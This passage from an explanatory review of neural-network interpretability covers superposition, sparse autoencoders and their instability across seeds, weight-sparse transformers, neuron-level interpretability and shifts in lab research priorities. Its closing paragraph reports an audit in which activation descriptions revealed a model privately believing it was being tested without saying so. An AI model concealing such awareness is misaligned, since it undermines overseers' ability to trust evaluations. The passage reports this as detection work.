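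That study used data with independent factors. Träuble and colleagues repeated the measurement with correlated factors and found that unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. This is a serious limitation because sensitive attributes are usually correlated with other things. Training on pairs of images greatly reduced the unfairness and sometimes removed it, but pairs that differ only in a sensitive attribute are among the hardest to collect.

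### Using separate features separately

A later task can also fail because the network that reads the features combines them badly. *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization* (Liu and Cao, 2025) tested two systems by giving them perfectly disentangled descriptions of objects from the simulated environments BabyAI and AI2Thor. The systems had to pick the object that matched a phrase such as "blue ball", a combination left out of their training.

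One system was a small network modelled on CLIP, which links images and text. It turned the whole phrase into a single vector and chose the correct object 68.8% of the time in BabyAI and 57.9% in AI2Thor. Liu and Cao's system learned separately what each word implies about each feature. For example, "blue" predicted the colour feature precisely but left the shape feature uncertain, while "ball" did the reverse. To interpret a new phrase, the system combined the words' predictions, giving more weight to the more certain ones. It chose the correct object every time in both environments.

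Both systems had the same features, so the difference came entirely from how they used them. This supports Montero and colleagues' suggestion that disentangled features may be necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations. However, the simulators supplied the features, so this test skipped the step from picture to feature, where the encoders trained on dSprites had failed.

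## Using the method on large models

The VAEs described so far had at most a few dozen features, for images that varied in a similar number of ways. A large language model has to handle far more concepts, including people, places, legal phrases and kinds of punctuation. It predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, this list has 3,584 numbers.

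A standard Gaussian is a poor target here for two reasons. First, features that follow N(0, I) are uncorrelated, and 3,584 numbers yield at most 3,584 uncorrelated weighted sums. Concept whitening has the same limit because it gives each concept its own axis. Second, a Gaussian feature is almost always active, lying within 0.1 of zero for only 8% of inputs. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so their features should usually be exactly zero. For example, a feature for court case citations should be zero on a page about gardening.

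### More concepts than dimensions

A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives them directions that are not quite at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. Such a network receives a list f with one value per concept, compresses it into a shorter list x = Wf, and then tries to recover the original:

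f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the directions of the concepts, and b is a learned offset. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions, their directions are 120° apart, and b is zero. Each concept is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Concepts present | Values before ReLU | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
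| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a concept exactly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the interference. When two concepts occur together they weaken each other, and three cancel out. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each occurs in half the inputs, the figure is 57%. Superposition therefore suits rare concepts but not factors such as size and position, which every sprite has. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the interference as distortion that a network incurs in return for capacity.

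As a result, single coordinates lose their meaning. In the example, the first coordinate of x is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others. Rotating the axes could fix the entangled face code, but it can't help here because two axes can't line up with three directions. In the small networks, the directions formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would hold for real networks.

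### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, a longer code may solve it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has many more features than the model has dimensions, but only a few may be active at once. Write h for the activations at one token. The encoder and decoder compute

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

and training minimises

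‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

where α sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest features, setting the rest to zero. With 16,384 features and K = 64, for instance, each feature is active on 0.4% of tokens on average.

Unlike the Gaussian penalty, the penalty on absolute values changes when a code is rotated, which matters for reading single features. Rotating the code (1, 0) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). The Gaussian density depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 for both codes, so the density is the same. The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the original axes, where only one feature is active. TopK also favours these axes. With K = 1, it keeps (1, 0) intact but drops half of the squared length of the rotated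 code.

The sparsity penalty favors axes aligned with the concepts only if the concepts are sparse. Suppose two concepts each have their own axis. When both are present, the code is (1, 1) and its absolute values sum to 2. A 45° rotation lowers that sum to 1.41 by moving everything onto one axis. If the concepts are independent, the rotated axes have the lower average penalty once each concept occurs in more than about 59% of inputs. Concepts that nearly always occur together have a similar effect, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may give a common combination its own feature.

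Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical argument for the method in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify represents the underlying concepts as weighted sums. If the concepts are also sparse enough, sparse coding can recover each of them from those sums, though not their order. To illustrate, they added a vision transformer's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled the model's representation of a picture with both.

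They also cite tests with people that predate the current interest in language models. Participants saw words that scored high on one feature of a word representation, plus one intruder, and had to spot the intruder. They were right 57% of the time with the original features and 71% with sparse ones, and agreement between participants rose from 70% to 77%. These results are more direct evidence of readability than most disentanglement scores, though they concern single words.

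*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that standard SAEs implicitly assume that the number of active concepts stays about the same throughout a text. But a model may accumulate concepts as it reads, and once more are active than the SAE's sparsity limit allows, the SAE loses some of the structure in the activations.

### Features from different random seeds

Duan and colleagues used agreement between random seeds to find disentangled VAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied much the same test to SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

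They paired each feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is fairly generous because it allows the two directions to be 45° apart.

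Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the shared fraction was 30%. Increasing the total number of features or the number active at once lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with the absolute-value penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

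Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted which texts activated it. Shared features scored higher on average, but one unshared feature, for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters or fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

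*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to treat a good description as weak evidence: SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical tests showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every explanation against an explicit alternative.

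#### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The higher average does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, because the two studies used different models, numbers of features and matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by their decoder directions alone.

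The researchers called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. Unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to account for their being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

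The unstable features of one SAE collectively covered nearly the same region of the activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. Training therefore seems to settle on different axes within that region each time. This is the rotation problem on a smaller scale. Sparsity determines the axes for concepts that are active in the right pattern, and the random seed determines the rest.

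Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and used the most stable ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normal SAE, so stability need not reduce accuracy. However, an SAE can be accurate without having stable features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes. Someone who relies on a single SAE feature should at least check that it reappears when the SAE is trained with another seed.

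### Placing concepts on chosen axes

SAEs are used to find concepts after a model has learned them. Some researchers instead try to use training to control where a concept is represented, as in concept whitening for image classifiers. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tests this on an autoencoder for colours, with a few hundred weights and a four-feature code. The loss pulls the codes for colours labelled "red" towards a fixed point and those for vivid colours towards a plane. Two more terms keep all codes at about the same distance from the origin and push the codes for different colours apart.

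The labels were deliberately unreliable. Pure red got its label only half the time, and other reddish colours sometimes got it by chance. Red still ended up where intended, and the other vivid hues formed a colour wheel around it. Red was the only colour with a fixed position, but the pull towards a plane probably contributed much to the wheel's formation.

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) reports that labelling less than 0.1% of the data was enough in further colour autoencoder experiments. Knowing the concept's direction in advance also made it possible to suppress the concept while the network ran, or to remove it by deleting weights, with little effect on other colours. But colours are an easy case because three numbers describe them completely. Neither experiment involved superposition, and labelling "deception" in a text is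 much harder than labelling red.

#### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs applied the idea at a far larger scale in Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 8.4 billion parameters. Part of the model's computation passes through 33,732 concepts that had labels during training. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

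Readable concepts need not severely weaken a language model, but it is less clear whether they give people control over it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested replacing Steerling-8B's concept values with chosen ones, and tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes that these methods could not correct the models' errors, even though their internal representations were nearly perfect. Furby and colleagues similarly found that correcting a dermatology model's concepts rarely changed its diagnosis.

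#### Gaussian versions of sparse autoencoders

Some researchers have also tried to bring back the VAE's Gaussian. The model in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines TopK selection with a VAE's sampling step and a KL term weighted by β. The paper also describes VAEase, a related hybrid by Lu and colleagues, who report that its codes are sparser than those of SAEs or VAEs of the same capacity.

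The two ingredients conflict because the Gaussian penalizes strong activations heavily. For a feature with mean μ, the KL term includes ½μ². Raising μ from 1 to 5 multiplies this part by 25, but multiplies an absolute-value penalty by only 5. A feature for a rare concept should be inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, so it fits the Gaussian badly. Sparser codes are encouraging, but they do not show that people can name the features.

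### Networks with few connections

A different approach is to limit the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few input and output connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

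To test the result, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed level. What remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary ones with the same overall loss. Deleting only this circuit from the full network made it perform much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

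#### Two circuits that people could follow

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections and works in two steps.

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is due to end, an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model then predicts the matching mark.

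Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that the circuit would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a convincing label, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

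#### The price

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits, which were chosen because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons.

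The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with extra layers that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

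Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether each remaining weight can be understood on its own. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To pass, a rule had to meet two conditions reliably on ten samples of new text: restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply had to recover at most 25%.

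In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule. In a pair of story-writing models with the same architecture, the share was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. In Pythia 70M, a small model, it was 0.4%. Sparsity helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists whether training can eliminate superposition as an open question. None of the methods it covers reduces superposition without making the model less capable.

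### Where the work stood in late 2026

Some researchers now doubt that superposition was the main obstacle. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that early image networks looked tangled because of flaws in their design and in the tools used to inspect them. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

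*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study co-written by Cammarata, reports firmer measurements on a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the most effect on the model.

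*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

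These results resemble those of the rotation test in image classifiers, where ordinary training had aligned some axes with concepts. A plausible reason in language models is that the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what it computes. If the findings hold up, researchers could study a model's own axes without first training an SAE. But even after naming most neurons, they would still have the harder job of explaining how millions of them work together.

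Two leading laboratories have moved away from that larger goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it.

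Tools that translate activations into words have advanced. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a linear map for each layer that reads out the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an autoencoder whose code is ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description.

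This removes the need to name numbered features, but the descriptions may still be wrong. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so nothing directly requires the text to be faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.
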